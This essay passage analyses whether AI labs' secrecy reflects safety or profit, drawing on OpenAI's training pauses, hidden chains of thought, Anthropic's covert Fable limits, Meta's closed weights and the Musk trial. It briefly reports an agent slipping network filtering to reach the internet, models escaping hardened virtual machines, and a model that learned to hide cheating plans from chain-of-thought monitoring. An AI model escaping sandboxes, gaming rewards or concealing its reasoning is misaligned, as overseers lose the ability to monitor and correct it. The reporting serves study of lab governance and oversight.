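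The slowdown continued after 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be working with a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

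On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had used its strongest models to attack its own defences, and that they had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The general halt was over by then, and the largest run may have gone ahead too, but the announcement doesn't establish that it did.

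The autumn pause is better evidence than the August one. It covered more work, lasted about a month, and followed an incident far less embarrassing than a break-in. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, but it had told the public in August that its monitoring and network controls were now much stronger, so being caught hiding a failure of those controls would have hurt it badly.

### A cost paid by a lab that publishes its weights

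The Chinese lab Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, so it has fewer secrets to protect than labs that keep theirs private. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model less useful to criminals. A model that knows less about attacks is also less attractive to security companies, which have to test their customers' defences.

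Moonshot's precaution didn't stop rivals from copying the model, because they could still download everything. That rules out the most common commercial explanation for caution. The precaution also fits the technical situation of an open-weight lab. Such a lab can't monitor how people use a model on their own machines or withdraw it after a mistake, so the most dependable safeguard is to leave the ability out.

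B is harder to dismiss. Governments that worry about open-weight models could restrict them, so Moonshot has a strong interest in showing that such models can be safe. The Chinese government's approval also matters to it. V may also be smaller than it looks, because someone with the weights and a collection of hacking material could train some of the ability back in. Moonshot's decision is good evidence that a lab will make sacrifices for safety even when it gets no secrecy in return, but not that Moonshot expected no other reward.

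### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that the Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Semafor reported that the dispute continued in September, when the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Claude Mythos.

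Anthropic was risking its contract of up to $200 million, and the label could scare off other companies that do business with the military. Anthropic may not have foreseen the label, but any company that refuses a large customer's terms knows the customer may leave. Refusing also had benefits. Many AI researchers dislike military work, and members of the public who fear surveillance may have thought better of the company. But these benefits were probably worth less than the Pentagon's goodwill, given how much power the US government has over the release of new models. Of the sacrifices described here, this one seems the most likely to have lost the company more than it gained.

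If OpenAI supplies the military anyway under its deal, Anthropic's refusal may have prevented very little harm. A lab that counted only consequences would have had little reason to refuse. Anthropic seems to have cared about not taking part, as people often do even when their refusal changes nothing, so V should include the value a lab places on staying out.

### Whether sincerity on one issue carries over to another

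The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer could do with Claude, not whether Anthropic should publish its training methods or show a parliamentary committee the passages it cut from METR's report. Spence's footnote applies here. Refusing military work is easier for a lab that cares about military misuse, so the refusal signals that concern. But refusing might be just as easy for a lab that hides its training methods purely to stay ahead as for one that hides them for safety.

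There is still some connection, because a company that gives up money for one principle may be more likely to act on others. An example with invented numbers shows how strong that inference might be. Suppose that half of all labs are principled, and that safety is the reason for 60% of a certain kind of secret at principled labs and 40% at other labs. If a costly refusal raises an outsider's confidence that a lab is principled from 50% to 90%, the chance that safety explains such a secret at that lab rises only from 50% to 58% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

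A lab's sacrifice is stronger evidence of its motive for secrecy if the secrecy itself caused the sacrifice, as when Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting Claude Mythos. It is also stronger evidence if the decision to make the sacrifice and the decision to keep something secret involved the same people and the same kind of harm. For example, OpenAI's pause helps show whether it sincerely fears what its models could do to other people's computers, and so helps explain its silence about the cryptographic weaknesses. The pause does little to explain why the company describes its training data so briefly.

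CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that businesses may count costs differently from governments and that not all signals are intentional. For example, a lab that skips a safety announcement might look careless even though it didn't mean to signal anything.

### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic weakened a central safety promise in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. It had pledged to hold back models that it couldn't make safe enough. Under the revised policy, it would no longer delay on its own while rivals continued. Anthropic argued that nobody would be safer if one company stopped and less careful ones didn't. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Khlaaf had long thought the policy focused too much on future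 catastrophes and too little on present harms such as chatbot errors.

OpenAI had already allowed for something similar in April 2025, when it added a clause to its safety framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Its reasoning was much like Anthropic's, that a strict rule does less good once the danger already exists elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work, although it could have looked for a way to use the clause.

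The argument about rivals is serious. If a pause by one lab prevents almost no harm, V is close to zero and even a sincere lab will not give up much to pause. Dropping the promise is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity. But Anthropic did not accept the same argument in the Pentagon dispute, even though a competitor was ready to take its place within hours. One explanation is moral, since many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Another is that losing a contract sets a lab back far less than falling behind in building better models. Both may be true, and they would be hard to tell apart without knowing what Anthropic would have done if the contract had been worth a hundred times as much.

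The revision is more informative about the original promise. A public pledge binds a lab only if someone will punish the lab for breaking it, and Anthropic could rewrite its policy without losing much. Anyone who treated the pledge as a costly signal had overestimated the penalty. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the "type shift problem". Signalling models usually assume that the sender's intentions are fixed, but the people in charge change, and so do their aims, especially as they gain power. A lab may have been sincere in 2023 but have different managers, investors and opportunities three years later.

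Private assurances are weaker still, because a lab loses almost nothing by breaking a promise that nobody can prove it made. After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, contributors to the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued over whether the company had broken a promise not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" of AI. One investor had reportedly heard this promise from Amodei, and others had the impression that senior staff had told them much the same, but nobody could produce a quotation.

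If Anthropic's objection is only to acting alone, it should be willing to stop when others do. OpenAI's August pause was a small and unfair test of this, because OpenAI had stopped only part of its work and was responding to its own accident. Anthropic answered that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A binding agreement would be a stronger test. Patell and Guest discuss having a government place assets in escrow, which it would recover if it kept its commitment and forfeit if it broke it. Several labs could back a promise to pause in the same way, and name in advance an outside body to decide whether they had kept it. A lab that expected to keep its word would lose little by joining, as long as it trusted that body.

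## Whether safety reasons follow the danger or the profit

The commercial pressure on a lab sometimes changes within days, because a rival may give away what the lab has been hiding or customers may threaten to leave. Publishing is still as dangerous as it was the week before. If the lab now discloses more, danger was probably not the main reason for its silence.

The danger can also change while the commercial value stays the same. Suppose biologists discover that an ordinary-looking dataset helps people design viruses, and a lab that has offered it for years takes it down. If no rival wanted the dataset, danger explains the removal better than profit does.

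To run this before-and-after test, an outsider records what the lab was withholding and the reason it gave, then works out whether the danger or the commercial value changed, and only then looks at what the lab did. The reason needs a separate record because a lab can keep the same secret and change its explanation.

| What changes | A safety motive predicts | A commercial motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
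| Secrecy starts to cost the lab customers, and the danger stays the same | The lab keeps the secret | The lab discloses more |
| The danger grows, and the commercial value stays the same | The lab discloses less | The lab changes nothing |
| The danger passes, and the commercial value stays the same | The lab publishes | The lab keeps the secret, perhaps for a new reason |
| Danger and commercial value grow together | The lab discloses less | The lab discloses less |

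### OpenAI's hidden chains of thought

The day OpenAI launched o1, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it would hide the model's reasoning. Its safety argument is that a model's chain of thought may reveal plans to do something bad, such as manipulate the user, but only if the model writes its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore must not train the model to make those thoughts polite or compliant. But untrained thoughts may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to read, so it shows them a summary.

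OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" alongside monitoring and user experience as a factor in its decision to hide o1's reasoning. The developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on its work, and he objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that customers were paying for reasoning they couldn't see. Since OpenAI admitted the commercial motive from the start, monitoring was at most a partial pretext.

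The monitoring argument also has a gap. It requires OpenAI not to shape the reasoning text through training, but OpenAI could meet that requirement and still show the text to users. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, fills the gap by suggesting that disclosure would give OpenAI an incentive to clean up the text during training. Users would complain about ugly thoughts, and the easiest way to stop the complaints would be to teach the model not to write such thoughts down. This worry is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI doubting that it could resist the incentive.

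In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that showed users the full text of its reasoning. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives R1's price from American providers as $7 to $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. The article describes o1 as slightly better at handling messy data from the web. But when o1 failed, it gave only a vague outline of its reasoning, while R1's full text once helped the writer trace a fault to another part of his software. The article judges R1 the better model for real applications.

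OpenAI responded quickly. On 31 January Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). About a week later OpenAI began showing fuller summaries of the reasoning of o3-mini, its newest model, but still hid the raw text. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation" but that users wanted to see it, so OpenAI would look for a balance. A company representative gave a different reason, that the raw text was hard to understand, according to Jackson's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025). The new summaries simplified the text, removed unsafe passages and translated it into the user's language.

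OpenAI disclosed more in February than it had in September. R1 had changed the competition by then, but it had not affected how easily OpenAI could monitor its own models. That favours a commercial motive, though only slightly, because a summary leaves the raw text untouched and so doesn't interfere with monitoring. A lab that cared only about monitoring could have made the same change, although it would have had little reason not to offer the fuller summaries in September. If we guess that such a lab had a 0.4 probability of improving its summaries in February, and that a lab guarding its business had a 0.8 probability, the ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the commercial motive.

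Weil's remark is stronger evidence. He mentioned only distillation when explaining why OpenAI would continue to hide the raw text, the part the monitoring argument is supposed to protect. He was answering customers in a forum, so he may have left out reasons he thought would interest them less. But OpenAI most likely had mixed motives, with fear of copying enough on its own to keep the text hidden.

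### What has become of the monitoring argument

The safety argument has gained support since 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI published experiments in which it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating, which OpenAI had feared would happen if it trained the reasoning text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that all the deceptive actions Anthropic found in Mythos 5 had left some sign in the chain of thought. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also learned much of what they knew about the agents' motives from their raw reasoning.

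Monitoring may not remain this useful. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. That gives labs another reason to avoid training that shapes this text. But none of this evidence directly shows that a lab has to hide the text from customers.

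Anthropic's practice suggests that it once saw no such need. While OpenAI was offering o3, Asimov's Addendum described Anthropic as the most transparent of the large developers because it showed users the full reasoning. By November 2026 Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's position. Its manual for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that recent Claude models can refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning, and that developers can get summaries instead. Anthropic charges customers for these refusals, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

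Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a safety reason for preventing distillation, warning that developers in authoritarian countries could copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. This argument differs from the one about monitoring, and it coincides almost perfectly with Anthropic's commercial interest. As models improved, both the danger of copying and the revenue lost to it grew, so we can't tell from the change in Anthropic's practice whether safety or profit motivated it.

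OpenAI could offer a clearer test of its motives by publishing a large sample of o1's raw reasoning. Free models have overtaken o1, so rivals would gain little by copying it. OpenAI is also no longer training o1, so complaints about the reasoning could not lead the company to train it in ways that make it less useful for monitoring. If OpenAI still refused, neither monitoring nor competition would explain the refusal well. The company might be worried about embarrassment, private information in the text, or later models learning from it.

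### Claude Fable 5's covert limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguarded version of Mythos, on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement described safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them detected a forbidden request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would be told. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions.

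The announcement left out another safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Anthropic would deliberately weaken Fable's help for people developing frontier language models, such as those building training systems or designing specialised chips, without telling them. According to the original card, as quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic could do this by modifying the user's prompt, by using "steering vectors", which adjust the model's internal activity, or by fine-tuning a small number of its weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

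Anthropic's stated reason was that it might speed up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The quotation came from its February risk report, so Anthropic had not invented the worry for the launch. It admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. The card added that Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would stop those most willing to break the ban.

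Researchers and developers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that academics would be unable to properly measure the model's abilities or do AI research in the public interest. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Ball's criticism carried extra weight because he did not habitually oppose safety measures. Zvi records that Ball considered Fable's other restrictions crude but basically necessary.

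Late on Wednesday, the day after the launch, Anthropic gave way and apologised. It would now visibly route requests for help with frontier development to Opus 4.8, and give software developers using the model directly a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that people can experiment with a visible safeguard until they find a request that gets through, so it has to be broader than an invisible one and will block more harmless work. Anthropic had chosen invisibility so that it could release Fable quickly with few mistaken blocks, and now called that "the wrong tradeoff".

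The danger of speeding up other developers did not change between Tuesday morning and Wednesday evening, so the anger ended the covert part of the policy. Anthropic kept the limit itself and accepted more mistaken blocks to keep it effective, which annoyed more customers. This shows that the company valued the limit, but it would have done so whether its motive was safety or profit.

### What each motive predicts about Fable

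The details of the policy are more informative than its survival.

| | Safety motive | Commercial motive | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from users | The lab hides safeguards wherever people could probe them, including those for weapons and hacking | The lab hides the limits that would annoy customers or alert rivals | It hid only the limit on AI development, for about a day |
| Exemptions for safety researchers | The lab sets up a way to vet them and let them through | The lab offers few, unless the researchers are no threat to its sales | At launch it announced plans for vetted access in cybersecurity and biology, but none for AI research |
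| The lab's own use of the model | The lab restrains itself if it fears faster progress in general, but not if it fears only careless rivals | The lab uses the model freely | It used the model extensively |

Lambert's case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* rests on the uneven secrecy. He asks why AI research didn't get the same visible safeguard as the other areas, and concludes that the policy looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic's explanation about probing doesn't fully answer him, since hackers can probe a visible cybersecurity safeguard too. A better answer may be that someone building a weapon must get no useful help at all, whereas weaker help is enough to slow a rival down, and that silently giving bad answers to a hospital's security staff could cause an accident. But Anthropic did not make this argument in its apology,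 and the uneven treatment still counts somewhat in favour of a commercial motive.

The system card's public description of the policy is evidence against a commercial motive. A lab that wanted to sabotage its competitors would have done better to say nothing, because the warning let them take their work elsewhere. The policy was also a poor way to make money, since it angered customers over 0.03% of traffic. Zvi points out that many more users would worry about sabotage than the policy would ever affect. But companies make commercial mistakes as well as ethical ones, so this mistake doesn't show which motive Anthropic had.

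Exemptions would be a better guide to motive. Lambert's later post, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that Anthropic should have created a programme giving academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. If Anthropic feared careless developers, it could check who the researchers were and what they were building, as it already planned to do for biologists. By September it had named verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity. But an exemption for AI research would be harder to police than it sounds, because a safety researcher who studies how models learn to deceive needs some of the same techniques as a competitor. Anthropic did offer Mythos 5, without Fable's classifiers, to vetted partners, but it chose them for their work in defending important software, so this doesn't meet Lambert's request.

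Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, criticized Anthropic for letting itself, the leading lab, use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that this would both advance the frontier and concentrate power. According to Fortune (2026), Howard proposed that the lab with the best model should instead promise not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else should have access.

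Howard's criticism is stronger than his proposal. If every developer except its maker used the best model, the nearest rival would soon overtake the maker, and the frontier would still advance. But he identified a real conflict in Anthropic's explanation. In the card, Anthropic expressed concern about "the overall pace of AI development", yet it adds to that pace whenever it uses Claude to build a better Claude. It described "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before the model's release. This conduct makes sense only on the narrower view that rivals are the problem because they are less careful. Anthropic may sincerely hold that view, but it is also the most convenient one for the company.

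Anthropic had some technical reason to think the danger was growing, since models were becoming more useful for AI research. However, it wrote in the same card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Zvi noticed the tension between that reassurance and a new safeguard against speeding up rivals. The two are compatible if even a modest acceleration is worth preventing. METR's later estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research makes the worry look more reasonable than it did in June.

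Anthropic's explanation has meanwhile become more commercial. In June the system card put safety first and the terms of service second. In November the developer manual listed the kinds of request that Claude may refuse. It described cybersecurity and biology requests by the harm they could do. For frontier AI, it did not mention danger and said that a request could help someone develop "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A section heading in the revised system card also calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards".

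The manual mentions harm in the neighbouring entries but not in this one, which suggests that at least some people at Anthropic regard this as a commercial restriction. However, a manual wouldn't be expected to give a full justification, and the revised card still gives the safety reason. Zvi, who largely defends the company, also suspects a mix of safety and commercial motives and considers both legitimate. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely. Overall, the episode is moderate evidence that commercial interest shaped the limits, but it is not good evidence that the safety concern was invented.

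### Meta's turn away from open weights

Meta made a larger change. For several years it published the weights of its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July 2024 letter that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He also thought hostile states would probably steal closed models, so keeping them closed would mostly disadvantage everyone else. He was open about Meta's interests too: the company's business didn't depend on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's technology.

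| Date | Meta's position on safety | Its business | Its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg argues that open models are safer | Meta lives on advertising and gives its models away | Llama 3.1 comes close to the best closed models |
| February 2025 | A new safety framework rules out releasing models that pose a "critical" risk | The strategy is still open | Llama 3 models are still its latest |
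| April 2025 | The framework remains in force | Meta publishes the weights of Llama 4 | Llama 4 disappoints many developers |
| June 2025 | The framework remains in force | Meta invests about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and starts a laboratory for superintelligence | The largest Llama 4 model is late |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it makes open | Meta recruits researchers at enormous salaries | Zuckerberg reports first glimpses of AI improving itself |
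| April 2026 | Meta says it hopes to open later versions | Meta releases Muse Spark without its weights | Muse Spark is much stronger than Llama 4 |

Zuckerberg's warning in July 2025 came a month after Meta changed its business strategy and about nine months before the closed model. The models Meta had released by then were weaker than some that Chinese labs were giving away, so the danger from them can't explain the timing. The danger Meta expected from future models might, since a company planning to build superintelligence has reason to think about safety before it succeeds.

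Meta's safety framework of February 2025 counts in its favour. Meta wrote it while openness was still its strategy, and the framework committed the company, at least on paper, to keeping some future models closed. Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that Meta might stop publishing weights if models became qualitatively different. So the concern predated the commercial reason for acting on it. But Meta had already promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a framework, and it did not have to give up anything until a model reached the threshold.

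Meta should also have held itself more closely to its own arguments for openness. If spies can steal closed weights, as Zuckerberg believed in 2024, then closing a model protects the public less than it protects Meta from ordinary competitors. He could have changed his mind for good reasons, such as better security or new evidence about weapons. But without an account of what had changed, it is hard to ignore that his safety argument suited Meta's business in both years.

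This still isn't much of a pretext, because Zuckerberg named the commercial reason himself. On the day of his warning, he told investors that some models had become so large that few outsiders could run them, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He also mentioned safety. Judging by the dates, it seems that a change in business strategy started Meta's move towards closed models, and that safety became a more serious additional reason as the models improved.

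### How the comparison misleads

Danger and commercial value usually rise together in AI. A model that is better at research is more useful to a paying laboratory, a competitor and a terrorist. When a lab tightens its secrecy just as its models improve, the timing therefore fits both a commercial motive and a safety one. Goldman notes that Anthropic released Fable just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, so the model's new abilities arrived when the company needed to impress investors. Because the launch fits either motive, the reversal the day after is more informative.

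A rival's release can change both the danger of publishing a method and the profit from keeping it secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing would cause 10 units of harm and lose the lab 10 units of revenue, but earn customers' gratitude worth 5. A lab that weighs only harm against that gratitude keeps the method secret, and so does a lab that weighs only revenue against it. Then a competitor publishes something similar that gives anyone 80% of the benefit. Publishing would now add only 2 units of harm and lose only 2 units of revenue, so both labs publish. An outsider who attributes both decisions to commercial pressure would be wrong about the lab that cares about harm.

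This defence works for only some of OpenAI's reasons. Once R1's reasoning was public, bad actors who wanted to train a reasoning model had less need for OpenAI's reasoning, so a lab worried about the spread of dangerous abilities could reasonably have relaxed. But OpenAI had said it was worried about monitoring its own models, and a rival's openness did not reduce that risk. An outsider therefore needs to know exactly which harm the lab named to judge whether a competitor's release reduced it.

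Dates can also mislead, because outsiders see when a lab announces a policy, not when it makes the decision. Meta's leaders may have decided to close their models well before July 2025, or not until shortly before Muse Spark. OpenAI must have needed some time to prepare its new summaries, so it could have started on them before R1 came out. Staff would know when these decisions were made, and internal documents would be better evidence than the order of the announcements.

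The choice of cases is probably the worst problem. People remember OpenAI's hidden reasoning, Fable and Meta because each caused an argument, and policies cause arguments when they look self-serving. People rarely complain when a lab quietly keeps a restriction that hurts its business after its competitors have dropped theirs. A fairer study would use saved copies of one lab's manuals and system cards to find every change in its disclosure policies over two or three years. Raters unaware of the outcome would then judge how the danger and the commercial pressure had changed before each policy change. The study would also have to include times when the pressure changed but the policy stayed the same.

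Comparing labs would also help. If several labs receive new evidence of danger at once but only one is losing customers, the others' behavior shows roughly how that lab would have responded to the evidence alone. The comparison is imperfect because labs differ in caution and often watch one another.

Evidence about motives is harder to cherry-pick when outsiders say in advance what would count. For example, an outsider could write down now what different exemptions from Fable's limit on frontier AI work would show. If Anthropic exempts vetted safety researchers at no extra charge and refuses a careless developer that offers to pay, its safety reason will look much stronger. If it sells the same exemption to a large competitor without asking about the competitor's safeguards, the limit was about money.

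## What internal records and employees reveal

A lab's employees know when it decided to keep something secret and what they argued about beforehand. Outsiders usually get an announcement written for customers, investors and regulators. A manager writing to a colleague has less need to make the decision sound noble, and may have to give the real reason to get anything done. If employees privately discuss only rivals while the lab publicly cites only danger, the safety reason is probably a pretext.

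People may tailor what they say to their audience even in private. A founder writing to a donor wants money, and a researcher texting the boss may want approval. But they usually aren't trying to persuade the public, which is why outsiders value what they wrote. Some of these messages emerge through discovery, in which a court makes the parties to a lawsuit hand over records. Employees also leak information, or resign and explain why, and executives occasionally answer reporters more frankly than the press office would.

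OpenAI has had to reveal far more of this than its competitors, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024.

### The founders' emails of January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis emailed Musk to object to its promise of openness. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the trial record. Hassabis argued that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world, and he linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?* Musk forwarded the email to the other founders.

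Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within the hour. The post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow so fast that nobody has time to react. Sutskever reasoned that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

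The safety argument in Sutskever's email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent its fear of openness to protect a product, because it had no product, revenue or shareholders at the time. Even earlier, in November 2015, Sam Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the released messages. But Sutskever was predicting what would make sense one day, so his email can't establish why OpenAI became secretive years later, when it had customers and billions of dollars from Microsoft.

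OpenAI was competing with Google even when it had no revenue. When Altman first suggested the project to Musk in May 2015, he wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Both men feared what a single company might do with the power AI would give it, so beating DeepMind was partly a safety aim for them. People who think this way can sincerely see keeping secrets from a competitor as a precaution.

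TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that OpenAI's openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". That is a little too strong, since one founder's bracketed remark about recruitment doesn't rule out other reasons. But if openness was even partly a way to hire people, OpenAI had a reason to become less open once it could hire without it, whether or not the danger had grown.

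The founders did not mention this self-interested reason to the press, but they gave the same safety reason in public as in private. In March 2016, a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that doing so seemed best for the world in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

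Hassabis had interests of his own. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff. If openness attracted researchers to OpenAI, DeepMind would gain by talking OpenAI out of it. Hassabis may have meant what he wrote in his private email, but he was still trying to persuade a competitor.

### Two reasons for keeping GPT-4 secret

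In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it left out details because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but did not say which mattered more.

Sutskever explained the secrecy in an interview with The Verge published the day after GPT-4's launch (Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to make, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He described safety as "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more capable of harm.

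Sutskever's answer is some of the best evidence available on why a lab kept a particular secret. He was a senior insider talking about a decision OpenAI had just made, and his answer was less flattering than it could have been. A company using safety as a pretext would have wanted him to put safety first. His answer suggests that OpenAI would have kept GPT-4's details secret even if the model posed no danger, though perhaps not if it had no competitors. It also makes his worry about later models more believable, because he didn't exaggerate the danger of this one.

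He was less forthcoming about the past. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Yet in 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, he already expected it to become less open. He may have meant that its early public promises were too sweeping, but readers in 2023 would have taken his answer to mean he had changed his mind.

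Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was withholding details of its training data because it feared copyright suits. Sutskever said that training data was technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in the data, so a legal motive remains possible.

### Openness as a weapon against rivals

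In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, five months before the GPT-4 report, Altman proposed giving away a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers (quoted from the trial record in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do this before Stability AI, a company known for open models, or anyone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

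Heath describes similar text messages from the same year in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, who became chief technology officer, hoped that reaching more developers would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks just because Stability was about to release a similar one.

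Discouraging other people from releasing powerful models could be a safety aim. Making it harder for start-ups to raise money is difficult to defend on safety grounds, unless Altman thought having fewer AI companies would make the world safer. The messages show that OpenAI's leaders considered competition when deciding what to disclose, as well as what to hide. They reveal little about whether those leaders feared stronger models, since GPT-3 was more than two years old by then.

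OpenAI evidently didn't carry out the plan. When Altman announced an open model in March 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as the company's first since GPT-2.

### What the trial settled

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. His complaint alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial rather than safety reasons, according to The Decoder. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, his lawyer told jurors that the two men had grown rich while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

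OpenAI's lawyers confronted Musk with his "Yup". He also had to admit that his company, xAI, had not open-sourced its advanced Grok models, though he said it would (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Both points made Musk look inconsistent, but neither is evidence of OpenAI's motive.

The defence's explanation of the secrecy is more useful. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, live notes from the courtroom, reports that OpenAI's side said in closing arguments that the company had publicly removed "open source" from its stated mission in 2022 to avoid accelerating competitors. This is a reporter's paraphrase, and like White's phrase about accelerating other developers, it fits either motive.

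Witnesses disagreed about OpenAI's priorities. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on the company's board, testified that in his experience it had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board only in August 2024. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, in *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony was about a model's release rather than secrecy, but it is a reason to treat Altman's own explanations with caution.

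Brockman was unusually direct about having mixed motives. Musk's side had found a line in Brockman's journal where he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" In his deposition, which Heath quotes, Brockman said that the mission was his primary motivation and that getting to $1 billion was definitely another.

None of this led to a ruling on motive. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors thus avoided the question of whether the founders had betrayed the charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had decided only that Musk sued too late. Gerrit De Vynck,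 who covered the trial for the Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes it was unclear how the jurors would have ruled on the main questions. Musk's lawyers promised to appeal.

### Employees who say they are afraid

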